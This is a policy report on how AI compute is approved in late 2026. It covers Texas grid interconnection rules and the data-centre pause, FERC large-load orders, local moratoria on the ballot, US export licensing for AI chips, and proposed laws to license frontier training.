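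On 5 November the commission's staff proposed a standard connection agreement, with comments due by 14 December. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, the customer would pay the full cost of the connecting equipment and a minimum bill based on its contracted demand. The draft would also let ERCOT reassign the customer's transmission capacity to another customer in specified circumstances.

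**Curtailment in emergencies.** When ERCOT has to order blackouts, the statute requires a way to cut off most customers that connect at transmission voltage after 31 December 2025. Critical gas facilities and some industrial plants are exempt. ERCOT can act earlier with large customers whose backup generators could supply at least half of their demand. Once it has used all the reserves it can buy on the market except those that stabilise the grid's frequency, it may have the utility order these customers to run their generators or reduce their load. The act also provides for a separate service that buys voluntary reductions from customers of at least 75 MW and gives them at least 24 hours' notice.

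Senate Bill 6 adds a permit-like decision if the owner wants to draw power directly from an existing power station. ERCOT has 120 days to study the arrangement, and the commission then has 60 days to approve it, refuse it or attach conditions. If the commission misses its deadline, the arrangement counts as approved. Only the commission, ERCOT, the utility and the parties to the arrangement can take part, so nearby residents cannot. No one has to show at any stage that the public needs the extra computing, which a certificate of need would require.

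### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, before ERCOT had told applicants how it would classify them, Governor Greg Abbott directed the commission and ERCOT to audit the data centres seeking connections and to approve no more until they had finished. According to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026), large customers had asked ERCOT for 474 GW, more than five times the record demand on its grid. Data centres accounted for about 90% of the requests.

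ERCOT postponed Batch Zero the same day and stopped approving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more to start drawing power. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) interprets the directive itself as covering data centres of every size in the queue. Both moves came ten days after the 24 July deadline for most large projects to post $50,000 per megawatt in security for a place in the study, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

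The pause did not cover data centres under construction that already had approval to connect, sites that generate their own power and stay off the grid, or parts of Texas outside ERCOT's territory (Houston Public Media, *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December*, 2026). About 50 counties, including El Paso, lie at least partly outside that territory. These exclusions mattered for frontier AI because one of the country's largest AI campuses, Stargate in Abilene, appears to have kept growing throughout the pause. Oracle had taken delivery of six of its eight buildings by 10 September, with a capacity that Epoch AI puts at 618 MW. Epoch estimates that the last two came online around 1 November (Kern, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase Project*, 2026).

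The audit covers financing and tax incentives, electricity use, water use, effects on neighbours, and ownership. ERCOT planned to check information from about 250 to 300 large customers. It also planned to question customers seeking 25 to 75 MW, of which it had counted 157 in April. ERCOT had already intended to look for false statements in applications during the group study. After the directive, it moved this check ahead of the study so that projects with inaccurate or incomplete information would drop out first.

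Regulators have less power over questions about neighbours. Holland & Knight's *Data Center Industry Responds In Wake Of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes* (2026) reports that regulators told a Texas House committee on 19 August that they had no explicit authority over such matters and would rely on voluntary statements from developers. The law firm has an interest because it founded a trade association for Texas data centres, but the regulators spoke at a legislative hearing.

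In September ERCOT published a provisional sorting of the applicants that suggests how much of the queue was speculative. It placed 204 projects (66.4 GW) in its most committed class and 158 (127.9 GW) in the second, and excluded another 373 (302.2 GW). The first class alone would add demand equal to almost three-quarters of the grid's record, which is a little over 90 GW.

On 21 September, Abbott extended the freeze by telling the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to halt permits for data centres until ERCOT completed the audit, as National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026) describes. ERCOT expected to finish by December, according to the trade publication DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* (2026). Within days, the agency mailed preliminary approvals for three gas plants meant to supply data centres,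 according to a report by the advocacy groups FracTracker and Public Citizen that Kern cites. Abbott's press secretary said the agency had approved no permits. Both statements could be accurate if the agency had not yet made a final decision on the plants.

The freeze on environmental permits ended early. On 13 November the governor's office told the agency that ERCOT had finished collecting information on community impacts, and permitting had resumed by 16 November, more than three weeks before the audit reports were due. The first permit appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion project at Starbase, according to a Politico report that Kern cites. But the grid pause still seems to be in force. National Law Review reported no public sign as of 28 November that ERCOT or the commission had lifted it. ERCOT must file its reports by 10 December, and the commissioners plan to discuss them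 on 17 December.

Slade, Stockton and colleagues report in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson* that Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised an immediate statewide moratorium on new data centre approvals and construction. She takes office on 19 January, so developers could have only about a month between the commission's meeting and another pause.

### Federal rules on large loads

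Texas can set its own terms because ERCOT's grid is largely outside the jurisdiction of FERC, the federal energy regulator. Elsewhere, FERC oversees the main transmission networks. On 18 June 2026, it ordered six regional grid operators to either explain why their existing rules were adequate for large loads or propose new ones. Utility Dive reported that FERC considered most of the operators' rules insufficient.

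All six grid operators have now filed proposals, and Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares them. FERC wanted clearer applications and studies, and wanted to protect other customers from paying for a large user's upgrades. It also asked for rules on loads built beside power plants, joint studies of the generators that serve them, and service options for customers willing to reduce demand on request. The proposals use similar tools, including size thresholds, deposits and proof that a project is ready. They differ on who pays for upgrades, how often the operator may cut a customer's power, and whether a project must bring its own supply. PJM, whose territory includes Virginia and Ohio, would study generators and large loads together in one faster process.

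In early December these were still proposals, and developers could comment on some of them. FERC encouraged regional filings rather than imposing one national rule, so the Department of Energy's proposed 20 MW threshold has not become a federal standard. FERC also left siting and retail rates to the states, so a grid operator's approval cannot override a county's refusal to rezone.

### Moratoria and the November ballot

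A widely repeated count, that voters passed 33 of 45 local measures in November, was only a partial result. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* published it the morning after the vote, and listed six more measures on course to pass, one defeat and five places yet to report. Later counts put the number of successful restrictions at 40 or more.

National Law Review has the clearest final count for 3 November, with 41 measures and 40 results in favour of new limits or requirements. This is slightly below Crowell & Moring's figure of more than 40. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) reports a full-year tally by Ballotpedia, an online election encyclopaedia.

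| Count | Measures | Results for limits | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engadget | 45 | 33, with six more projected | Morning after the vote |
| National Law Review | 41 | 40 | 3 November, all counted |
| Alaska Native News | 44 | 43 | Bans and pauses, reported after the vote |
| Chen | At least 50 | 46 of 47 decided | All of 2026, as of 4 November |

The trackers probably differ on what to include, but none shows more than one defeat for the restrictions. That defeat was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings before the local government could approve large industrial projects.

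Many of the measures stop short of a ban. The most common approach, especially in the Midwest, is to cap electrical demand, typically at 25 MW. More than 78% of voters in Sunbury, Ohio, supported such a cap, which would block a $2 billion data centre that Amazon planned to start building in 2028. Upper Sandusky's voters adopted the same limit after campaigners qualified for the ballot with 229 valid signatures, 17 more than they needed. The Ohio communities of Granville, Hubbard and Urbana voted for bans. Some towns in Maine approved 180-day pauses. In Kansas, one measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

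Loudoun County's elected board also voted in September to pause new data centre applications, DCD reported. Abbott imposed his pause by instructing state agencies rather than through a statutory moratorium. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, also backed a statewide moratorium during her campaign, but in both states it remains a promise. Slade and colleagues, who write for an outlet that campaigns against the industry, counted at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who supported a federal moratorium.

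### Local control and the cost of delay

Residents who support these limits mostly want lower bills, cleaner air and a say in what gets built near them. Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Capital B that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on doors (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026). The article traces much of the opposition to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution from xAI's site and the lack of public oversight. Across the local votes, 77% of voters favoured restrictions.

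That percentage comes from about 266,000 votes, or roughly 6,000 per measure, in places where residents had often organised to get a question onto the ballot, so it can't be treated as a measure of national opinion. But an August survey by the news outlet Heatmap pointed in the same direction, with 75% of respondents opposing data centre development in their communities.

Developers and the officials who support them stress jobs and tax revenue, and warn that delays will send both elsewhere. Oracle's representatives have promised 1,000 long-term jobs at Abilene and about $30 million a year for the city, even after a tax abatement. The Texas Tribune reported that running the campus would take about 100 people, according to Kern. Abilene's sales tax revenue through May was 34% higher than in the same period the previous year, but rents there have risen by nearly 50%.

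There is less evidence that delay moves capacity to other places. The day after Abbott's directive, the law-firm briefing in Mondaq advised developers in a hurry to consider options that avoid ERCOT's process. This shows that lawyers expected some projects to look for another route, but not how many did. Kern finds that the Texas projects being built tend to have their own power and a committed customer, and cites a Chevron plant that will supply Microsoft without using the grid. Moving off the grid spares other ratepayers some costs, but if the replacement is a gas plant, it can worsen the local pollution that residents were trying to prevent.

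The two sides also disagree about what counts as a real project. A strict deposit requirement protects ratepayers by discouraging companies from reserving power they may never use, but it favours companies that can tie up tens of millions of dollars. The commission's softer final rule makes entry cheaper for both smaller AI developers and speculators. Requiring proof of a committed customer might distinguish the two better than a larger fee would, though it would favour the biggest cloud companies, which can be their own customers.

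### The safety of AI models

None of these decisions depended on the safety of AI models. Senate Bill 6 never mentions artificial intelligence, and a customer can meet the bill's requirements without disclosing what its computers will do. The Texas audit's question about ownership is the most relevant to safety, because the answer would help identify who controls a cluster. FERC's orders deal with service, cost and reliability. The ballot measures that National Law Review reviewed dealt with power demand, size, land, local incentives and the public's role in approvals.

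Some voters may have had AI itself in mind. In an NBC exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the poll combined the two subjects, so it can't distinguish fear of the models from anger about electricity bills.

Local limits can still restrict AI computing as a side effect, though a 25 MW cap still allows a good deal of it. Under the same assumptions as the earlier estimates for Blackwell chips, a site of that size could perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, in a little over nine days and 10²⁶, the threshold in the American laws, in about three months.

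## Getting a licence to export AI chips for a cluster abroad

A company that builds a cluster outside the United States may need US permission for its chips, even after local authorities have approved the site and the power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides on export licences, and where the rules require one, the supplier can't ship until BIS grants it. Of the approvals described so far, this is the closest to a permit for AI computing capacity itself. BIS is independent of the applicant, considers how much computing power is going where and who will use it, and can refuse. A company that installs the same chips in the United States for its own use doesn't need to apply.

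### Exports, re-exports and transfers

An export is the shipment of an item out of the United States. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of user or use within the same foreign country. BIS can require a licence for any of these. A dealer in Singapore may therefore need a BIS licence to sell servers to a buyer in Malaysia, even though the servers are not shipped from the United States.

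The rules also cover chips that have never been in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over advanced chips made abroad with certain American technology, software or factory equipment. These include advanced Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. According to *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), the Nvidia H100 performs 1,978.9 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,831. Multiplying by bits makes the choice of number format matter much less than it does for a trigger based on speed alone. The strictest controls start at a TPP of 4,800, or lower for chips that fit a lot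 of performance into a small area.

### The quotas of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion rule. It would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions based on the destination and the location of the buyer's headquarters. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes three groups of countries.

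Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based in these countries could buy chips for use there without a licence once they had signed a certification. Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, and BIS would presume that it should refuse licence applications for them. All other countries were in Tier 2, including India, Singapore, Israel and some members of the EU and NATO. Treatment depended on both the location of the chips and the headquarters of the buyer's ultimate parent company. Patel and colleagues give the example of Volvo, the Swedish carmaker, which the rule would have treated as Chinese because China's Geely owns most of it.

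Each Tier 2 country had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, according to the text archived in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). BIS would presume approval of licence applications until the licences granted for a country reached its quota, then refuse further applications. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that a government could double its quota by aligning its export controls, clean energy and technology security with American policy.

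Small orders needed no licence. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year after signing a statement, and a copy went to BIS. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company and all its subsidiaries combined, so a group couldn't get a larger allowance by ordering through several subsidiaries.

A **validated end user** is a buyer that BIS has approved in advance, so its suppliers don't need a separate licence for each shipment. The framework offered data-centre operators two kinds of approval. One of these, universal status, was open only to companies based in Tier 1 countries and covered sites in any country outside Tier 3. A company with this status had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in Tier 1 countries and could place no more than 7% in any one country outside Tier 1. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the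 United States.

National status covered a single country and gave each company a quota that rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS set these quotas so that a cluster would be about a year, or one generation, behind what the agency expected the most advanced models to need. Applicants had to list their current and potential customers and explain how they could prove that the chips were still in the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers.

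Both kinds of operator had to meet security standards based on those for the US government's most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and have an accredited outside assessor confirm this every year. The conditions included a ban on windows in the core server areas and a 15-minute response time for intrusion alarms. Operators also had to report their chip counts to BIS twice a year and admit its inspectors.

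One condition was close to a training licence. An approved operator needed BIS's permission to train a model above the framework's control threshold outside Tier 1, or to rent out computing for that purpose to a company based outside Tier 1. The threshold was initially 10²⁶ operations and applied only to models whose weights the developer kept private. Operators could still serve finished models to customers, and fine-tune a large model if this took no more than 25% of the operations used in its original training.

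### What a Malaysian company could have bought

Suppose the framework had been in effect in late 2026, and a cloud company based in Malaysia, a Tier 2 country, had wanted chips for a data centre there. The table converts the rule's figures into H100s and GB300s. Conversions by Patel and colleagues imply that the GB300, a newer Nvidia chip, has a TPP of about 60,000.

| Route | Limit in TPP | H100s | GB300s |
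|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | 26.9 million a year for each buyer | 1,699 | 448 |
| Ordinary licence | 790 million for all of Malaysia, 2025–2027 | 49,901 | 13,166 |
| National validated end user, end of 2026 | 4,273 million for each company | about 270,000 | about 71,200 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5,064 million for each company | about 320,000 | 84,400 |

An order for 1,500 H100s would have needed only the signed statement. For 20,000, the company would have had to send BIS a purchase order with its licence application, and would probably have succeeded if other Malaysian buyers had left enough of the quota. One large buyer could have taken the whole quota, which Patel and colleagues equate to a single cluster costing around $1 billion. For 100,000, the company would have needed national validated status, which would have required an arrangement between Malaysia's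 government and Washington. Purchases under the exception or by validated operators would not have counted towards the quota.

The small-order allowance of 1,699 H100s would draw about 2.4 MW, or roughly 0.5% of the power of a 500 MW campus. It is not far below the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used for V3, and a buyer could have passed that number with two years' allowances. The national quota of 49,901 H100s was large enough for a frontier training run by the standard of the American laws, since at 40% utilisation those chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in about two months.

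### Withdrawal

Most of the framework's requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025. That month BIS told its enforcement officers not to enforce them and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Industry and American allies and partners protested at the time, according to the firm's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

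The Trump administration turned to promoting exports. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* reports that in October 2025 the Commerce Department launched a programme to select complete packages of American AI technology and market them to other countries. The abandoned framework remained in the regulations for a year and a half, and companies couldn't be sure which parts of it still mattered. BIS formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, the rule now in force, and stated that it had never enforced the framework.

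### The rules in late 2026

The new rule has no country quotas or small-order exception, and it ended the validated end user scheme for data centres. Exporters already needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to any company based in China or another embargoed country, wherever the chips were going (Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026)). BIS has now added five countries where it sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips to China.

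| Destination or buyer | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China and Macau, H200-class chips sent from the US | Licence; BIS decides case by case if the exporter meets the conditions |
| China and other embargoed countries, more powerful chips | Licence; BIS presumes refusal |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Licence, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the US |
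| United Arab Emirates | Licence, unless only preapproved entities take part |
| A data centre anywhere that gives companies based in embargoed countries more than 12 million TPP, about 758 H100s | Licence; BIS decides case by case |
| Most allied countries, other buyers | No licence |

Under the new rule, the imaginary Malaysian company needs a licence for any number of H100s, whereas the framework let it buy up to 1,699 without one. Large orders are also less predictable. With no fixed quota on what BIS may approve, the company can't calculate in advance how much it will get. An American company building next door needs no licence for the destination, but the rule requires monthly reports on such shipments, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Sellers also have to ask data centres about their customers, because BIS will presume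 that a seller knows of a prohibited use if the data centre refuses to answer.

**The Gulf states.** Before 2025, exporting chips in any quantity to many Middle Eastern countries already required a licence, and Patel and colleagues note that the framework's small-order exception would have loosened the rules for them. The November rule restored the older requirement for the groups of countries that include Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes separate terms for the United Arab Emirates, under which a transaction needs no licence if every party is on an approved list. These terms keep, for one country, the validated end user approach of approving the buyer rather than each shipment.

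**Companies that design their own chips.** The rule also affects new suppliers of AI chips. A factory that makes or packages an advanced chip must presume that it is a controlled data-centre chip unless the designer has a recognised status or the factory can rebut the presumption in other ways. The rule has narrowed those other ways. Holland & Knight warns that designers in places such as Israel will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

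### Selling H200s to China

The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100 but more memory. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, set the terms for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, so BIS can still refuse a licence to an exporter that meets every condition.

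The volume cap limits total exports of a product to China and Macau to 50% of what American customers have received for use in the United States, counted in TPP from the product's first American shipment. If American customers had received a million H200s, Chinese customers could receive up to 500,000. The cap grows only while American customers keep buying the same product, so it will tighten in practice as they move to newer chips.

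To pass the supply test, the exporter must show that sales to China won't delay any American order for its advanced chips or divert factory capacity from chips of similar or better quality for American users. BIS can check for delays against order books and delivery dates. Diversion is harder to verify because it depends on what a factory would otherwise have made. The test doesn't cover whether the Chinese buyer needs the capacity.

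**Outside testing.** Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must test it there, although the laboratory may test a sample rather than every chip. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in any party beyond its fee. It confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. The test can take place after BIS approves the licence, so it helps to enforce the licence's terms but doesn't necessarily inform the decision to grant it.

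The exporter must also describe the buyer's security and customer checks, certify that the chips aren't for military or weapons use, and list any remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. A separate proclamation imposed a 25% import duty on certain advanced chips, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The duty affects chips bound for China because those made in Taiwan must first enter the United States for testing.

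These terms cover only direct exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will refuse licences for re-exports to China and for sales to Chinese companies' sites abroad. The January rule therefore made it easier to get a licence for an H200 in Beijing than for the same chip in a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia.

BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year. When BIS posted the rule, however, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had said China was rejecting the H200. Even with an American licence, a sale requires a Chinese buyer who wants the chip and is free to take it.

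### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced a bill on 30 April 2026 that would put part of this system into statute. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would require a BIS licence for each sale of advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. BIS would have to send the application and the proposed licence to two congressional committees at least 30 days before approval. Officials would also have to certify, with supporting analysis, that the sale wouldn't help the buyer's country with military or surveillance work or weaken the American lead in installed computing power. The committees would have time to object but could not block a licence under the bill.

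The bill would cancel existing licences and stop new ones until officials had sent Congress a national AI strategy. The H200 could then be sold again with a licence, because it reached the market before 2026 and its TPP is below 21,000, where the permanent ban starts for chips of that age. For chips first sold after 1 January 2026, the ban would start at a TPP of 4,800, so a new chip with a third of the H200's performance would be illegal to sell to China.

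Another part of the bill would let a "trusted United States person" skip the usual licence when sending chips to countries that aren't under an arms embargo, provided that it kept ownership and control of the chips. It would have to keep most of its computing power in the United States and undergo a yearly audit or attestation. BIS would also have to consider extending the exemption to some allied countries.

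The Senate referred the bill to its Banking Committee the day it was introduced, and BillTrack50's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) lists no later action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Whether quotas keep frontier training in trusted places

The Biden White House argued that the quotas would give other countries enough chips for public services and local business while guarding against diversion. BIS never enforced the quotas, so the best available evidence on this argument comes from what happened without them.

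Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and Chinese companies that couldn't buy the chips rented time on them in those countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS now says its 2023 rules already prohibited this. Chip exports to these four countries and one other now need licences, so two administrations with very different views on export promotion have identified the same problem.

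This is better evidence that the problem existed than that the framework would have solved it. The boom started before the framework existed, and in January 2025 Patel and colleagues were already tracking about 3 GW of data-centre capacity under construction in Malaysia. They also expected smugglers to keep buying small quantities through shell companies, which the small-order exception would have made easier. The national quotas alone would still have allowed a training run of 10²⁶ operations. For approved operators, the explicit restriction on training and the checks on customers would probably have done more than the limit on chip numbers to keep frontier training in Tier 1.

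### Whether quotas favour the largest cloud companies

Patel and colleagues called the framework regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon and Google. One approval would have let each of them build in most of the world, while a company from a Tier 2 country would have needed a separate approval for each country. An American operator with a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in Malaysia, 20,000 more than the quota for all ordinary licences there.

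The figures are also evidence against the charge. A Malaysian operator with national status could have held 320,000 H100s at home in 2027. To put as many there under the 7% limit, an American company would have needed about 4.6 million in total. Patel and colleagues themselves expected most of the largest specialist AI cloud companies, including CoreWeave and Abu Dhabi's G42, to continue almost unaffected. Smaller operators from Tier 2 countries would have suffered most if they couldn't meet the security conditions or their governments had no arrangement with the US government.

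The quotas never applied, so no company gained or lost market share through them, though the prospect of them may have changed some plans. The preference for American operators remains. The November rule exempts American-based recipients in the five newly listed countries, but it gives a small American cloud company the same exemption as Microsoft. The AI OVERWATCH Act would exempt trusted American owners in many more countries.

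### Whether quotas push buyers to other suppliers

Critics also feared that a country which had used up its quota would turn to China's Huawei. Patel and colleagues objected to the framework, but they called the argument that Huawei and China could use it to gain influence abroad incorrect. The quotas never bound anyone, so neither view was tested directly, and the evidence from other restrictions is mixed. When Chinese companies couldn't buy advanced American chips, many rented the same chips in neighbouring countries, which suggests that they still preferred American chips. But if Sacks was right about the H200, easier licensing wasn't enough to bring back buyers in China.

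The Commerce Department defended the H200 sales as a way to strengthen the American technology ecosystem (BIS (2026)). The senators behind the AI OVERWATCH Act evidently consider it unsettled whether China would slow its own chip production if it could buy American chips, since their bill requires a strategy that would have to determine this.

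## Applying for a licence to train or deploy: the proposals

American export controls don't apply to a company that trains a frontier model in the United States on chips it already owns. Six proposals, none of them law, would fill part of that gap. Three come from researchers and campaigners and three from members of Congress. Four would let an authority refuse permission to train or release a model. Of the other two, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would only require developers to take part in federal testing, and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would halt construction of AI data centres until Congress passed further laws.

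### The six schemes

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief by ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, comes closest to an ordinary licensing system. Developers would need a licence to train models using more than 10²⁵ operations. Cloud providers and data centres would need a compute licence once they exceeded 10¹⁷ operations per second, and companies building products on a licensed model would need an application licence.

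Anthony Aguirre's plan in Keep the Future Human relies more on fixed caps and hardware controls. Developers would register runs above 10²⁵ operations without waiting for approval, but large clusters would need regular remote permission to keep computing. The plan also sorts AI systems into five risk tiers. In the highest tier that Aguirre would allow, a national authority would have to approve a safety and security plan before training.

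Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects an approval requirement to develop from weaker requirements. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs and later submit risk assessments. Eventually they might have to wait for a regulator's approval, as people who launch rockets or conduct some high-risk biological experiments already do.

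U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system commercially without taking part.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) on 23 September 2026. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the act would permanently ban superintelligence and immediately pause work on other advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department before building or selling advanced AI.

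Sanders had introduced a separate bill, S. 4214, in March. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would ban building or upgrading AI data centres nationwide until Congress passed laws meeting a list of conditions.

| Scheme | Status | Trigger | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Proposal | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a computing site | Training licence | Application licence for products built on the model |
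| Keep the Future Human | Proposal | 10²⁵ FLOP, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or capability tier | Registration; approval of a plan in the top permitted tier | Approved safety case in the upper tiers |
| Belfield | Proposal | Largest runs, above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 | Notice, later approval | Later, approval based on tests |
| Hawley–Blumenthal, S. 2938 | In committee | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Duty to take part in testing, with no consent needed | Deployment barred for those not taking part |
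| Sanders–Casar, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 | In committee | 10²⁵ FLOP, as reported | Charter and pre-development plan | Final approval |
| Data-centre moratorium, S. 4214 | In committee | AI data centres, as the bill defines them | Construction halted | None until new laws pass |

### Licensing a developer, a run, a model or a data centre

A licence for a developer, such as the Sanders–Casar charter, lets officials examine a company's security, management and record once for many projects. Revoking it would stop all of the company's frontier work, so a regulator might hesitate to do so over one bad decision.

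ControlAI's training licence and Belfield's pre-approval each apply to a single training run. Refusing permission can prevent a dangerous model from being built, but the examiners have only a plan to judge. If the licence covers the finished model instead, they can test it, but by then the developer has paid for the training and somebody could steal the model's weights. Belfield argues for acting earlier mainly because governments often learn what a model can do only after training or even after release.

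A data-centre licence applies to the owner of the chips, whoever the customers are. It can therefore catch an unlicensed developer who rents computing power, if the owner checks its customers. ControlAI's compute licence would require these checks and hardware tracking, but it wouldn't by itself show which job the chips were running.

### What the applicant sends in

Accounts of the Sanders–Casar trigger differ in detail. Stan, citing the sponsors' section-by-section summary, gives 10²⁵ operations or more. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, gives more than 10²⁵. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) mentions only "certain technical requirements", and the sponsors' one-page summary has no figure. The bill probably applies at 10²⁵ operations and above. It is unclear whether the new department could later change that number. If it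 could not, correcting the number would take another act of Congress.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's threshold is more than 10²⁶ operations, according to LegisLetter's summary, *S. 2938*. A developer could therefore fall under one bill but well outside the other.

For a training licence, ControlAI would require a plan for reducing risks, including procedures for shutting down a system whose risks prove unacceptable. Belfield would ask for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that an activity is acceptably safe. Nuclear power plant operators already write them. The developer would describe the capabilities it expects, the risks, its information security and its plans for testing. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would submit pre-development plans under the Sanders–Casar bill, but doesn't specify whether work could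 begin before the department approved the plans.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no application form, but its requirements are the most intrusive of the proposals. On request, a developer would have to give the Energy Secretary its code, training data and model weights. Government testers could then examine the model directly instead of relying on the company's account. The department would also become a target for theft, because it would hold several companies' models in one place.

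**Protection of incumbents.** Critics of licensing argue that large companies can afford lawyers and safety teams, while a new competitor may not be able to. Belfield, who had runs of about 10²⁶ operations and above in mind, answers that only a few companies can afford frontier runs, perhaps once or twice a year, and that compliance would add little to the cost. At a threshold of 10²⁵, a start-up could need a licence. An optimistic estimate put the computing cost of a run that size at about $7 million, and the staff to prepare a good safety case might cost a noticeable share of that. ControlAI's compute licence would apply to clusters as small as about 100 H100 chips, which a university or a small cloud company can own. The objection seems strong against ControlAI's threshold but weak against a high threshold for training runs.

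A pause would raise a different competition problem. Tom's Guide reports that the Sanders–Casar bill wouldn't automatically ban existing chatbots. Companies with a strong model already on the market could probably keep selling it, while rivals couldn't lawfully train a comparable one until the department began operating.

### Who decides, and by what standard

ControlAI would turn national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, into independent regulators. A board, advised by a scientific group, would set thresholds and could order a model shut down. Aguirre would leave approval of training to the developer's own country, but a release in his upper tiers would need approval in every country where people could use the model. The Sanders–Casar bill gives the decision to a cabinet department, advised by an expert board.

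**Expertise in government.** The Blaze's *Bern notice*, an opinion column against the Sanders–Casar plan, questions whether the federal government could oversee technology that its own developers struggle to understand. It cites the Postal Service's $9 billion loss in 2025 and a $598.4 million operating loss at the passenger railway Amtrak, but concedes that these don't prove an AI regulator would fail. They are poor comparisons, since financial losses don't show whether officials can evaluate a model. Staffing is a more serious worry, because a regulator would have to hire people whom AI companies also want, and an advisory board that meets occasionally can't replace full-time examiners.

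The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would start with testing and leave the decision on licences until later. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the testing programme and 360 days to recommend a permanent system, possibly including certification and licensing. It would revise the recommendation every year. Congress would then have test results to work from, but frontier models would meanwhile go on sale without anyone's approval.

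None of the four schemes that would allow refusal gives a numerical level of acceptable risk. Belfield would stop a training run if the regulator could not be assured that the risks were low enough. For the top permitted tier, Aguirre asks for a safety case "guaranteeing bounded risk" at release and an off switch that nobody can remove. His tiers depend on how many of autonomy, generality and intelligence a system is strong in. A model strong in one needs no permission to train, one strong in two needs registration, and one strong in all three needs approval. He rates GPT-4 as strong only in generality. However, a developer may not know its next model's tier until it has trained the model.

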